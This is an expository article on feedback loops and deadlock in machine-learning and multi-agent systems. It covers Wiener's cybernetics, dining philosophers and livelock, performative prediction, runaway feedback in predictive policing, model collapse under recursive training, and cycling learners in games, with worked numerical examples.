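# Failure modes of feedback loops and deadlock in learning and multi-agent AI systems

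## What feedback loops and deadlock are

In a feedback loop, a system's output changes its own later input. In a deadlock, every party waits for something another party holds, so none can proceed. Engineers have worked on feedback loops since the steam engine, and on deadlock since computers began to run several programs at once. Machine learning systems can suffer from both, often because of how their components connect rather than a fault in any one of them. For example, a model may train on data that earlier models shaped, or several programs may keep reacting to one another.

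### Feedback

The household thermostat is the standard example of feedback. It increases the flow of fuel when the room is colder than the setting and cuts the flow when the room is warmer. In *Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1948) calls such feedback negative because it opposes what the system is already doing. Positive feedback amplifies a deviation. For example, a microphone too close to its own loudspeaker picks up the amplified sound, which is then amplified again, until a faint hum becomes a howl. "Positive" and "negative" do not mean good and bad here. Compound interest is positive feedback, and a badly designed thermostat can cause violent swings in a house's temperature even though its feedback is negative.

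A one-line rule shows all of these behaviours:

x(t+1) = a + b·x(t)

Here x(t) is the system's state at step t, a is a constant external input, and b is the multiple of the current state that feeds into the next step. If a = 10 and the state starts at 0, the first five steps are as follows.

| b | x(0) to x(5) | Fixed point | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75, 19.375 | 20 | settles |
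| −0.5 | 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25, 6.875 | 6.67 | settles, alternating from side to side |
| 1.5 | 0, 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25, 131.875 | −20 | runs away |
| −1.5 | 0, 10, −5, 17.5, −16.25, 34.375 | 4 | swings ever wider |

A fixed point is a state that the system's update rule leaves unchanged. Setting x(t+1) equal to x(t) and solving gives x* = a/(1 − b), which exists for every b except 1. Substituting the deviation from that point, d(t) = x(t) − x*, into the rule gives d(t+1) = b·d(t), so after t steps the deviation is bᵗ times its starting value. If b is between −1 and 1, the deviation shrinks toward zero and the state settles at the fixed point. If b is above 1, the deviation grows and the state moves away in one direction. If b is below −1, the deviation also grows but changes sign at every step, so the state alternates between the two sides of the fixed point, further out each time. If b is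 exactly −1, the swings stay the same size. With a = 10, for example, a state that starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 10 forever.

In one step the state changes by (b − 1)·d(t). The feedback is positive when b is above 1, because the change is in the same direction as the deviation, and negative when b is below 1, because the change is in the opposite direction. Negative feedback can still be unstable, as when b = −1.5 and each correction is two and a half times the size of the error.

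Overcorrection of this kind is an old problem in ship steering. Wiener explains that if the feedback in a steering engine is too strong and acts with some delay, the rudder overshoots, the next correction overshoots still more, and the mechanism ends in "a wild oscillation". He also calculated how strong feedback can be before a device becomes unstable, which depends on how the response is delayed. If a device subtracts from its input a multiple of its own output, delayed by a fixed time, the multiple must stay below 1, which is the threshold b = −1 in the rule above. A device that responds gradually in a single stage, without a fixed delay, is stable with feedback of any strength, but with three such stages in a row there is a limit again.

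An attractor is a state or repeating cycle toward which a system moves from many different starting points. In the first row of the table, the fixed point 20 is an attractor; a start at 100 gives 60, 40, 30, 25 and ends in the same place. In the third row, −20 is a fixed point but not an attractor, because a start at −19 gives −18.5, then −17.75, and keeps moving away. Real quantities have limits, and if x in the last row must stay between −20 and 20, the attractor is a cycle. The swings grow until they hit the limits, and x then alternates between 20 and −20 forever, from any start except 4.

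### Models, agents and their loops

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes how such a model is used to make decisions. The model learns from past cases with known outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid their loans. It then estimates the outcome for a new applicant, and a rule turns that estimate into a decision. The simplest rule approves everyone whose estimate is above a threshold.

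A language model is trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes by predicting a word or part of a word, adding it to the text, and predicting again from the longer text. An agent is a program that chooses actions toward a goal. A language model becomes an agent when the software around it turns its output into actions, such as running code or sending a message, and adds the results to its input.

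In a retraining loop, a model's outputs or decisions shape the data used to train it or a successor. For example, a music service suggests songs, listeners play many of them, and the next version of the model trains on those plays. A song that gained plays by chance early on can then be mistaken for a popular one. Baumann treats this kind of loop, between an algorithm and its environment, as a mechanism that amplifies bias over time. Retraining loops can also cause model collapse, the loss of quality or diversity in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

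In a run-time loop, a model's outputs return to it as input while it is in use, and its weights don't change. For example, when someone keeps tapping the middle suggestion above a phone keyboard, each accepted word joins the text from which the keyboard predicts the next one, and the same phrase tends to recur before long. A language model generates each word from the text so far, including its own earlier words, so every long answer it gives is a run-time loop.

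An interaction loop runs through two or more agents, each reacting to what the others do. For example, two booksellers might let software set their prices. One program charges 5 per cent less than the rival to attract bargain hunters, and the other charges 10 per cent more because its owner has better reviews. Each round of adjustment multiplies the price by 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045. This factor is the b in the rule above, and because it exceeds 1, the price grows, doubling after sixteen rounds. If the second program charged only 4 per cent more, the factor would be 0.988 and the price would drift toward zero. Both policies make commercial sense, and someone inspecting either program alone would find nothing wrong.

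Deleting the text ends a run-time loop, because the loop has changed nothing else, but it does nothing about a retraining loop, whose effects are in the weights and the stored data. One system can contain several loops at once, for instance when conversations between agents later become training data.

### Deadlock, livelock and oscillation

Parties that depend on each other can also come to a standstill. *System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971) gives an example from the operating systems of its day. One task needs a file on disk and must wait for the disk to become available. A second task controls the only channel to the disk but is waiting for the first to finish updating another file, so neither can continue. Neither task needs more than the machine has, so checking each task's needs against the machine's capacity would not reveal the problem.

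Deadlocks can also occur over resources other than hardware. Coffman and colleagues give the example of cars on the four sides of a square, where each car occupies the space that the next one needs. They also list four conditions that together define a deadlock, one of which is that the parties wait for each other in a closed circle. In feedback terms, a deadlock is a fixed point, because every party follows the rule "wait until the other lets go" and doing so leaves the state unchanged.

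In a livelock, the parties keep acting and reacting but make no progress. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) describes two storage machines in a warehouse that head for the same shelf. Each detects a possible collision and retreats to yield. If both keep returning and retreating indefinitely, neither serves the shelf. A monitor that only checks whether the machines are moving would not detect the livelock.

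Resolving a deadlock can produce a robust livelock. *The Deadlock Problem*, a 1980 overview by Isloor and Marsland, describes a database in which two processes block each other. An arbitrator aborts one and restarts it, and the restarted process runs into the same conflict at the same point. Small differences in timing do not break the cycle, because it tends to synchronise itself, which makes it an attractor.

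Oscillation is the repeated return of the same pattern. Müller counts every oscillation that blocks progress as a livelock, but not every livelock as an oscillation, because agents can keep dodging one another in new ways without returning to an earlier state. Outside such conflicts, oscillation may be harmless, as when the temperature in a heated house swings half a degree around the thermostat setting.

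The best-known illustration of deadlock is the dining philosophers problem, which the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra set as an examination question in 1965 and published in *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* (1971). His colleague Tony Hoare gave it its name. Five philosophers sit at a round table and alternate between thinking and eating, with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each philosopher needs two forks to eat the spaghetti and can use only those immediately to the left and right, so two neighbours can never eat at the same time.

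Suppose all five follow the same rule: take the left fork as soon as it is free, then the right one, eat, and put both down. As long as at least one philosopher is thinking, somebody can get two forks. But if all five become hungry at the same moment, each takes the fork on the left, and no fork remains on the table. Each then waits for the neighbour on the right to put down a fork, which that neighbour will do only after eating.

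### Where the two ideas come from

Engineers analysed feedback long before computers existed. Wiener credits the physicist James Clerk Maxwell with the original treatment of the steam engine's governor, which opens the valves when the engine slows and closes them when it speeds up. Wiener looked for the same mechanism in living things, and called the resulting field cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. It grew out of his wartime work with the engineer Julian Bigelow on predicting aircraft paths for anti-aircraft guns. The two concluded that voluntary movement also depends on feedback. For example, a hand reaching for a pencil moves so as to reduce the remaining distance.

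If so, excessive feedback should produce a recognisable disorder. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether there was any condition in which a patient who tries to pick something up overshoots and goes into uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was one, called purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum. Wiener contrasts it with tabes dorsalis, a late effect of syphilis that destroys much of the sensation from the legs. The muscles are sound, but without this feedback the patient must watch his feet to walk and falls over when blindfolded. A patient with purpose tremor does receive feedback but responds to it out of proportion.

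The tremor supports the idea well because the theory came first and the patients fitted it. Wiener's second comparison is more speculative. He notes that a high-speed computer may fall into a circular process that nothing seems to stop. Operators first clear its memory, then try an abnormally large electrical impulse, and as a last resort disconnect the faulty part. He likens the circular process to the worry of an anxiety neurosis, which might draw in more and more neurons until too few remain for ordinary thought. But he had no experience in psychiatry, and he explicitly said he was not claiming that a particular mental illness comes from a particular defect in the brain's organisation.

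Deadlock became a subject of study when computers began to run several processes side by side. Leslie Lamport (2021), in *Dijkstra Book Chapter on Concurrent Algorithms*, traces the field to a one-page paper from 1965, in which Dijkstra asked how any number of processes can share something that only one may use at a time, such as a printer. Dijkstra allowed no assumptions about how fast each process runs, and he rejected any solution in which the processes could keep blocking each other, as in "After you. No, after you", however improbable that was. This was a strict demand at a time when programmers established correctness by testing. Lamport points out that processes of unknown speed can usually interleave in infinitely many ways, so no set of tests can cover them all.

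Dijkstra called deadlock "the deadly embrace" and used the phrase in a chapter title of his manuscript *Cooperating sequential processes*, also from 1965. According to Lampson (2023), his work began to influence most system builders only in the late 1970s.

### What counts as failure

From here on, "failure" means a state that no participant or designer wanted and that the system does not leave without help. Runaway growth and standstill both count. An oscillation that dies down by itself does not, nor does a halt that the designer intended.

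The second half of the definition follows an old usage. Isloor and Marsland write that once no member of a group will give up what it holds, only "some external agency" can break the deadlock. The opposite extreme is what Dijkstra in 1974 called self-stabilization. Lamport explains that a self-stabilizing system eventually reaches a correct state from any state, without outside help. Most systems lie somewhere between, and the same standstill can be a deadlock or not, depending on whether the participants end it themselves. Four cars that arrive together at a four-way stop, each obliged to yield to the next, are in deadlock if all of them keep strictly to the rule. Usually one driver pushes forward and the others allow it, which ends the standstill without outside help.

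The first half of the definition is harder to apply because it depends on whose wishes count. If the two booksellers' programs settled at a steady high price, both owners might be content. Their customers would be worse off, but this would not be a failure under the definition.

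## Theory of models retrained on data they have influenced

Most learning theory assumes that data come from a fixed source that the model's predictions do not affect. Theorists have dropped this assumption in three ways: a prediction may change the outcome, a decision may determine which outcomes are recorded, or a model's own output may replace the records. Each round of retraining then acts as an update rule, and theorists study its fixed points and whether repeated retraining reaches them.

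### Predictions that change the outcome

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because an authoritative forecast changes what people do and so undermines itself. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in the 1950s. If forecast and outcome are both numbers between 0 and 1, and the outcome depends on the forecast without sudden jumps, then the graph of outcome against forecast is an unbroken line from the left edge of a square to the right. The line must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal, so at least one forecast comes true even though everyone has read it. The argument proves that a correct forecast exists but gives no method for finding it.

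In machine learning the usual method is to retrain. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, asked when that works. Write θ for the model's adjustable values and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once a model with those values is in use. They call D the distribution map. Retraining fits each new model to the data that its predecessor brought about:

θ(t+1) = the θ with the smallest average loss on D(θ(t))

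A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from its deployment gives the same model, making it a fixed point of retraining. The loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller loss when each is measured on the data its own deployment would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues separate the two with a biased coin, which one can also read as lending. Applicants belong to one of two groups, X = 1 and X = −1. The model has a single value θ and puts an applicant's chance of repaying at ½ + θX. The true chance is ½ + (μ + εθ)X, where μ is half the difference that would exist between the groups without the score, and ε is the effect of the score, because a good score brings a low interest rate and makes repayment easier. If the loss is the squared error, the best fit to the data is the true chance, so

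θ(t+1) = μ + ε·θ(t)

This is the rule x(t+1) = a + b·x(t) again, with a = μ and b = ε. If both are 0.2, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, and the model settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The optimal model is at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333, which minimizes the average loss on the data that result from using the model, ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

The stable model correctly predicts that 75 per cent of the group X = 1 will repay. The optimal model predicts 83.3 per cent, but only 76.7 per cent repay. The optimal model still has the lower loss, 0.1833 against 0.1875, because its more extreme score makes repayment more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, in contrast to learning, and compare stable models to echo chambers. A stable model always fits the data collected under it, even where a better model exists.

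Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how much the data change when the model changes. Two models a distance d apart produce data distributions at most εd apart in earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change, so the slopes for these two models differ by at most βεd. The strong convexity γ is the least curvature of the loss, and if it is above zero, the loss has a single lowest point. A change in slope shifts that point by at most 1/γ times the change, so after retraining the two models are at most (εβ/γ)·d apart. If ε is less than γ/β, each round brings any two models closer together, and retraining converges to the same stable model from every starting point.

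To illustrate the threshold, suppose a navigation service forecasts the delay on a road. Without a forecast, the delay would be 30 minutes, but each minute of forecast delay leads some motorists to avoid the road, which cuts the real delay by c minutes. The service uses each day's real delay as the next day's forecast, so the new forecast is 30 minutes minus c times the old one. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the threshold is c = 1.

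| c | Successive forecasts, in minutes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10, 22, 12.4, 20.1, 13.9, 18.9 | settles at 16.7 |
| 1.2 | 10, 18, 8.4, 19.9, 6.1, 22.7 | swings widen until 0 and 30 alternate |

In the second row a forecast of 13.6 minutes would come true, but retraining moves away from it.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that none of the conditions can be dropped. In one counterexample, the loss is y·θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and y equals ε times the θ currently in use. This loss has no curvature, so its minimum is at one end of the range. If θ starts out positive, retraining moves it to −1, then to 1, and it keeps alternating between the two however small ε is, as long as ε is positive.

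Later work drops the conditions by weakening the definition of "stable". *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a model picked at random from all those a no-regret learner has deployed is approximately stable, whatever the distribution map. A no-regret learner is one whose average loss over time comes to match that of the best single model in hindsight. For example, suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise. No single forecast is stable, but a learner whose forecasts hover around ½ sees about as many ones as zeros, and ½ is the best forecast for such data. The drawback, according to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), is that the number of models the learner must deploy grows as a power of the accuracy required. When the predictions concern loans or medical care, each deployment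 tests a model on real people.

The data can also shift when no people are involved. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, analyses neural networks that help control robots. A robot that cannot balance unaided needs a controller while engineers collect training data, so the network learns from the states this controller produces. Once the network acts too, the robot reaches other states. Lippi calls the resulting loss of performance the action error. In one dimension, let e be the extra push from the network's imperfect weights at each step, and let φ be the fraction of a deviation that survives a step under the old controller, which stays on as a stabiliser. The deviation settles at e/(1 − φ), so with φ = 0.9 a push of 0.01 becomes a lasting deviation of 0.1. Near the best operating point, this deviation raises the cost function by about half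 its curvature times the deviation squared.

Lippi's remedy is to let the network keep learning, but slowly. The learning rate must stay below 2/L, where L is the greatest curvature of the loss. Above that limit, each correction overshoots by more than the original error, as in Wiener's steering engine. In a simulation of a joint that stiffens as it bends, a network with fixed weights failed, while one that continued learning in small, capped steps kept the joint on its intended path. Without the cap, the joint began to oscillate rapidly. The analysis holds only near the operating point.

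### Records that follow the patrols

Predictive policing software uses past incidents to forecast where crime will occur, and police patrol accordingly. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a loop in which crime stays the same and only the records change. In the model, one officer covers two areas, A and B, and an urn holds a ball for every recorded incident, marked with its area. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area marked on it. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball for that area. Ensign and colleagues consider the result correct if each area receives patrols in proportion to its crime.

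Even if the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of patrols that goes to A settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and early luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each kind, every share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. An officer who chose an area each morning by tossing a fair coin would soon learn that the rates were equal.

With unequal rates the result is no longer random, but it is worse. Suppose a patrol discovers a crime with probability 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, and let x be A's share of the balls. New balls for A arrive at a rate of 0.10·x, and new balls for B at a rate of 0.11·(1 − x). A's share of the new balls is therefore

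0.10·x / (0.10·x + 0.11·(1 − x))

This is 0.476 at x = 0.5 and is less than x for every x between 0 and 1, so each new record lowers A's share on average. The only fixed points are 0 and 1, and only 0 is an attractor. Ensign and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, B ends up with all the patrols, although its correct share is 52.4 per cent.

The proof covers only the long-run limit and doesn't show how quickly the urn approaches it. Each new ball changes the proportions less as the urn fills, and in this example the number of A balls grows as the 10/11th power of the number of B balls. From a start of 100 balls each, A's share would fall to 10 per cent only after about three trillion recorded incidents. The shift is faster when the two incident rates differ more or old records are dropped sooner. The paper also simulates two districts of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of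 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Because real software trains on a limited window of data, each ball in the simulation has a 1 per cent chance of being removed per round, which keeps the urn small and new records influential. In runs of 1,000 days, all patrols eventually went to the first district, although its share in proportion to incidents would have been 56.7 per cent.

Police also learn of crimes from residents' calls, which in this model do not depend on where the officer is. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, the first district receives about 60 per cent of patrols in the long run, according to the paper's formula. Including the calls prevents the runaway feedback but leaves a bias of three percentage points.

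Ensign and colleagues remove the bias by discarding some records. After a discovery, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball names the other area. Adding an A ball requires a patrol in A, a discovery there and a second draw of B, so its probability is x·0.10·(1 − x). The probability of adding a B ball is (1 − x)·0.11·x. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so new balls arrive in the ratio 10 to 11 whatever the current allocation. An area that receives 90 per cent of patrols loses, on average, 90 per cent of its discovered records. Survey statisticians get the same effect by weighting each answer by the inverse of the chance of asking that person.

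The correction filters the software's inputs, so it needs no access to the software's internals. In year-long simulations of PredPol, a commercial system, allocations varied wildly from run to run without the filter and fluctuated around the correct share with it. However, the filter discards data. When patrols are split 90 to 10, it keeps only 10 per cent of the discoveries in the busy area. It also cannot correct for an area that is never patrolled, because that area produces no data.

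### Curves fitted to their own samples

In the simplest mathematical model of model collapse, the generative model is a bell curve with an adjustable mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). In each round, one draws n samples from the current curve, uses their mean and variance to define the next curve, and then discards the samples.

The variance shrinks because it is measured from the mean of the samples used to estimate it. The samples' squared distance from the curve's mean averages v, the current variance. Their average squared distance from their own mean is smaller, because the sample mean is the point that minimises it. The difference equals the squared distance between the two means, which is v/n on average. The expected variance after one round is therefore v − v/n, or (1 − 1/n)·v, and after t rounds it is (1 − 1/n)ᵗ times the original. With n = 100, 37 per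 cent remains on average after 100 rounds and 0.7 per cent after 500.

Meanwhile, the mean wanders. In each round, its expected squared error grows by v/n and the variance shrinks by the same amount, so the two always add up to the original variance. The curve eventually narrows to a spike, typically about one original standard deviation from the true mean.

Statisticians usually remove the factor 1 − 1/n by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that even with this correction, the variance goes to zero with probability 1 for any n of at least 3. Each round now multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but the product of many such factors tends to shrink. For example, a rise of 50 per cent followed by a fall of 50 per cent leaves 75 per cent of the original variance. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025)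 calculates that the logarithm of the factor averages about −1/n, so with 100 samples the variance typically still falls by about 1 per cent per round.

According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the dataset must grow faster than linearly to keep the variance from vanishing. The total loss depends on the sum of 1/n over all rounds, where n is the sample size in each round, and this sum grows without limit if n is 100, 200, 300 and so on. The same analysis shows that the distance between the curve and the original almost surely levels off, so the process counts as collapse under one definition but not under another.

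### Keeping old data and adding new

Matters improve greatly if nobody discards anything. Suppose each generation adds n samples from the current model to a growing pool and refits to the whole pool, and consider the mean alone. The new samples have the current mean plus a random error. If they replace the old ones, the errors add up at full size, and after G generations the expected squared error is G times that of the first fit. If they join the pool, they make up only 1/G of it, so generation G adds its error at 1/G of its size. The expected squared error is then

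1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G²

times that of the first fit. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

| Generation | Error if old data are discarded | Error if all data are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |
| no limit | grows without limit | 1.645 |

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found this bound for linear regression in 2024. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, proved it for a wide class of statistical models when samples are large. The bound holds even though the share of real data in the pool, 1/G, shrinks toward zero. But the error never falls below that of the first fit, so the extra generations add computation without improving accuracy. Dey and Donoho also simulated a scheme that needs less computation because it refits each time to n random samples from the pool. Its error seemed to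 level off at a higher value, though they could not tell whether it would stay there.

The estimates can improve on the first fit only if fresh real data are added to the pool. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) found exactly how much is needed for bell curves in any number of dimensions, when the learner cannot tell real samples from generated ones. In each round, the newly added real samples make up some fraction of the whole pool. The estimates converge to the truth if and only if these fractions add up to infinity over all rounds. With batches of constant size, the pool grows in proportion to the number of rounds t. If real data make up a fixed share s of every batch, the fractions are about s/t and their sum is infinite, so any fixed share above zero is enough. The share may even shrink toward zero like 1/ln t, but not as fast as 1/√t.

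The error shrinks more slowly when most of the data is synthetic. If a fraction α of each batch is synthetic, the batch centres on a point whose error is α times the current error. Round t therefore multiplies the error by about 1 − (1 − α)/t, and the squared error falls as t to the power −2(1 − α). Below α = ½, ordinary sampling noise hides this effect, and doubling the data halves the squared error, as with purely real data. Above ½, halving the squared error takes more data: 32 times as much if 90 per cent of each batch is synthetic, and 10¹⁵ times as much if 99 per cent is. Turgeman and Tirer conclude that detecting synthetic data is most useful when such data dominate but real data still arrive. In their simulations with a million samples, of which 90 to 95 per cent were synthetic, the real samples alone would have been worth about a thousand times as much as the mixed pool.

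Fresh data remove random errors, which average out, but not systematic ones. Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step, and for numerical reasons they stop slightly early, which leaves a faint blur. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, studied models in which each generation trains on a fixed share of fresh data plus the previous generation's output. Even if every other step is perfect, the models converge to a blurred version of the data. With half the data fresh, half of the final distribution carries the blur of one generation, a quarter carries that of two generations, an eighth that of three, and so on. The blur affects fine detail most. If each generation stops a little later than the one before, so that the blur it adds shrinks toward zero, the blur no longer accumulates.

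Models also train on one another's output. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent such a system as a network with an arrow from each source to each model that trains on it. A source with no incoming arrows is stable. It may be a supply of real data or a model that trained once on real data and has not changed since. If a model trains only on its own output, its errors accumulate without limit. Any model downstream of it collapses too, even one that also learns from a stable source, because averaging a growing error with a constant one still gives a growing error. A model avoids collapse only if every model that feeds into it receives data from a stable source, directly or through other models. The stable source need not be real data, which fits the common practice of training a small model entirely on the output of a larger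 one.

### What the loops have in common

Pagan and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort loops by the part of the decision process that the decision feeds back into. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe the resulting types:

- **Outcome loop:** the decision changes the outcome, as when a high interest rate causes a default.
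- **Feature loop:** the decision changes a recorded fact about a person that the model later uses.
- **Individual loop:** the decision changes the person's own characteristics.
- **Sampling loop:** the decision changes how many people from each group remain in the population, and a group may vanish from the data altogether.
- **Model loop:** the decision determines which cases enter the training data.

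The lending example is an outcome loop. The urn is a model loop, since the crime rates stay the same and only the records depend on the patrols. A curve fitted to its own samples resembles an extreme model loop, in which all the training data is earlier output. The remedy depends on the type of loop. Reweighting can repair the urn's records because the true crime rates can still be sampled, but reweighting loan records cannot show how borrowers would have fared at a different interest rate.

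In all three cases, the data carry a fraction b of the old model's state into the new one, following the rule x(t+1) = a + b·x(t). In the lending example, b is ε. For the urn with equal crime rates and for the mean of the self-fitted curve, b is exactly 1, the one value at which the rule has no unique fixed point. Nothing then pulls the state back toward the truth, so random errors persist. Adding a share of fresh real data lowers b to α, and the correction for the urn lowers it to 0 because the new records no longer depend on the allocation. Keeping old data leaves b at 1 but makes each new error smaller.

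Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, describe the whole cycle as one rule that turns each data distribution into the next. They give conditions under which the distribution narrows to a spike or spreads out without limit. When the distribution is of a model's prediction errors, the spike is the more deceptive result, because the errors go to zero and the model looks successful, but the data may have come to agree with the model. Pagan and colleagues find that feedback loops can perpetuate or reinforce a bias, but can also reduce it.

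### Whether real systems meet the assumptions

The distribution map of Perdomo and colleagues requires a given model to produce the same data whenever it is deployed. This fails if borrowers gradually work out how the model scores them. The sensitivity ε is also hard to measure, because a bank would have to compare the data that result from deploying several different models. When Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, they had to simulate the applicants' reactions with a formula in which they set ε by hand. Their guarantee also requires a strongly convex loss, which deep neural networks generally lack.

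Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols discover crime, and residents report it, at the true rate. They cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and warn that their correction might then fail. If two areas had equal crime but officers recorded twice as many of the offences in one, the corrected urn would send two thirds of the patrols there, and that share would persist.

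Turgeman and Tirer compared their theorem with a diffusion model that they trained repeatedly on small photographs. Later generations produced better images than the first whenever some of the new data were real, and they improved more slowly when more of the data were synthetic, as the theorem would suggest. But when most of the new data were synthetic, the improvement eventually stopped, whereas the bell curve would have kept converging. Turgeman and Tirer suspect that their simple training method and small model caused this. A systematic error of the kind that Khelifa and colleagues describe could have the same effect.

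The collapse proofs also assume that generated samples enter the next training set at random. On the web, people post the outputs they like and delete the others, and developers filter what they collect. The next model therefore trains on selected outputs, which may be better or worse than average, so the formulas from these proofs do not apply.

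## Theory of several learners adapting to one another

In the loops of the previous section, the data usually responded to a single learner. In an interaction loop, each learner's data come from other learners that are also changing. Game theorists model this as a game, which consists of players, their possible actions, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A player may also use a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Learners that always move toward higher payoffs may circle a Nash equilibrium forever without reaching it, or settle at one that is bad for all of them.

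### Two learners that circle each other

Suppose one player controls a number x and wants the product x·y to be small, while the other controls y and wants it to be large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither player can change the product alone. At each step, both players move in the direction that currently helps them, with step size η:

x(t+1) = x(t) − η·y(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + η·x(t)

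Squaring both lines and adding them gives the new squared distance from the equilibrium. The terms −2ηxy and +2ηxy cancel, which leaves

x(t+1)² + y(t+1)² = (1 + η²)·(x(t)² + y(t)²)

The distance grows at every step, however small η is. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1 per cent per step, so after 100 steps the distance is √(1.01¹⁰⁰) = 1.64 times its starting value. Each step turns the pair about 5.7 degrees around the equilibrium, so a full circle takes 63 steps and ends 37 per cent further out. With η = 0.01, the pair moves only 3 per cent further out per circle, and in the limit of infinitely small steps the path is a closed circle.

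The problem is that each player picks a direction as if the other would not move. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) studies the x·y game as a simplified version of training a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images, another tries to tell them from real ones, and the two train against each other. If the players of the x·y game take turns, so that y responds to the new x, the pair stays on a closed ellipse without diverging or converging to the equilibrium.

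The extragradient method, which dates from the 1970s, does reach the equilibrium. Both players work out where an ordinary step would take them, note which direction would help them there, and then take their real step in that direction from where they started:

x(t+1) = x − η·(y + η·x) = (1 − η²)·x − η·y

y(t+1) = y + η·(x − η·y) = (1 − η²)·y + η·x

The squared distance is now multiplied by (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴, which is less than 1 for every η between 0 and 1. Looking ahead adds the terms −η²·x and −η²·y, which pull each player's number toward zero and so provide negative feedback that the original rule lacks.

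| Rule, with η = 0.1 | Squared distance per step | Distance after 100 steps, starting from x = 1, y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both players move at once | × 1.01 | 1.64 |
| Players take turns | rises and falls slightly | between 0.97 and 1.03 |
| Both look ahead | × 0.9901 | 0.61 |

Looking ahead requires two gradient calculations per step. Optimistic methods need only one, because they estimate the next gradient from the last two. Each player moves by twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the x·y game with small steps, this works almost as well. Gidel and colleagues also tried these methods on real image generators and improved on earlier results by 4 to 6 per cent on two standard measures of image quality. Their convergence proofs do not cover that case, because the proofs assume the losses have a regularity that is missing in such networks.

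### Cycles and chaos

No-regret learners, which on average come to match the best fixed choice in hindsight, behave much like the players in the simple x·y game. A large family of them uses a method called "follow the regularized leader". The player adds up what each action would have earned so far and favours the actions with the highest totals, while a penalty term keeps the action probabilities from jumping to extremes.

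*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) analyses such learners playing a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. In equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability one half. The paper proves that if such a game has an equilibrium in which every action has a positive probability, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

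The proof uses two facts about learning in continuous time. First, a certain measure of distance from the equilibrium never changes, just as the radius stays constant in the x·y game with infinitely small steps. Second, the learning process preserves volume in the space of accumulated payoffs, so a region of starting points cannot shrink to a single point. The equilibrium is therefore a fixed point but not an attractor. A small disturbance moves play to a neighbouring orbit, where it stays. The result holds even if the players use different penalty terms, and it extends to networks of players in which each pair plays a zero-sum game. Play can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium involves no randomness.

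Real learners take steps of finite size, which can greatly change their behavior. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) compares three step-by-step rules that become identical as the steps shrink to zero. With finite steps, the rules can behave very differently even in symmetric games with two actions per player, with outcomes ranging from convergence to chaos.

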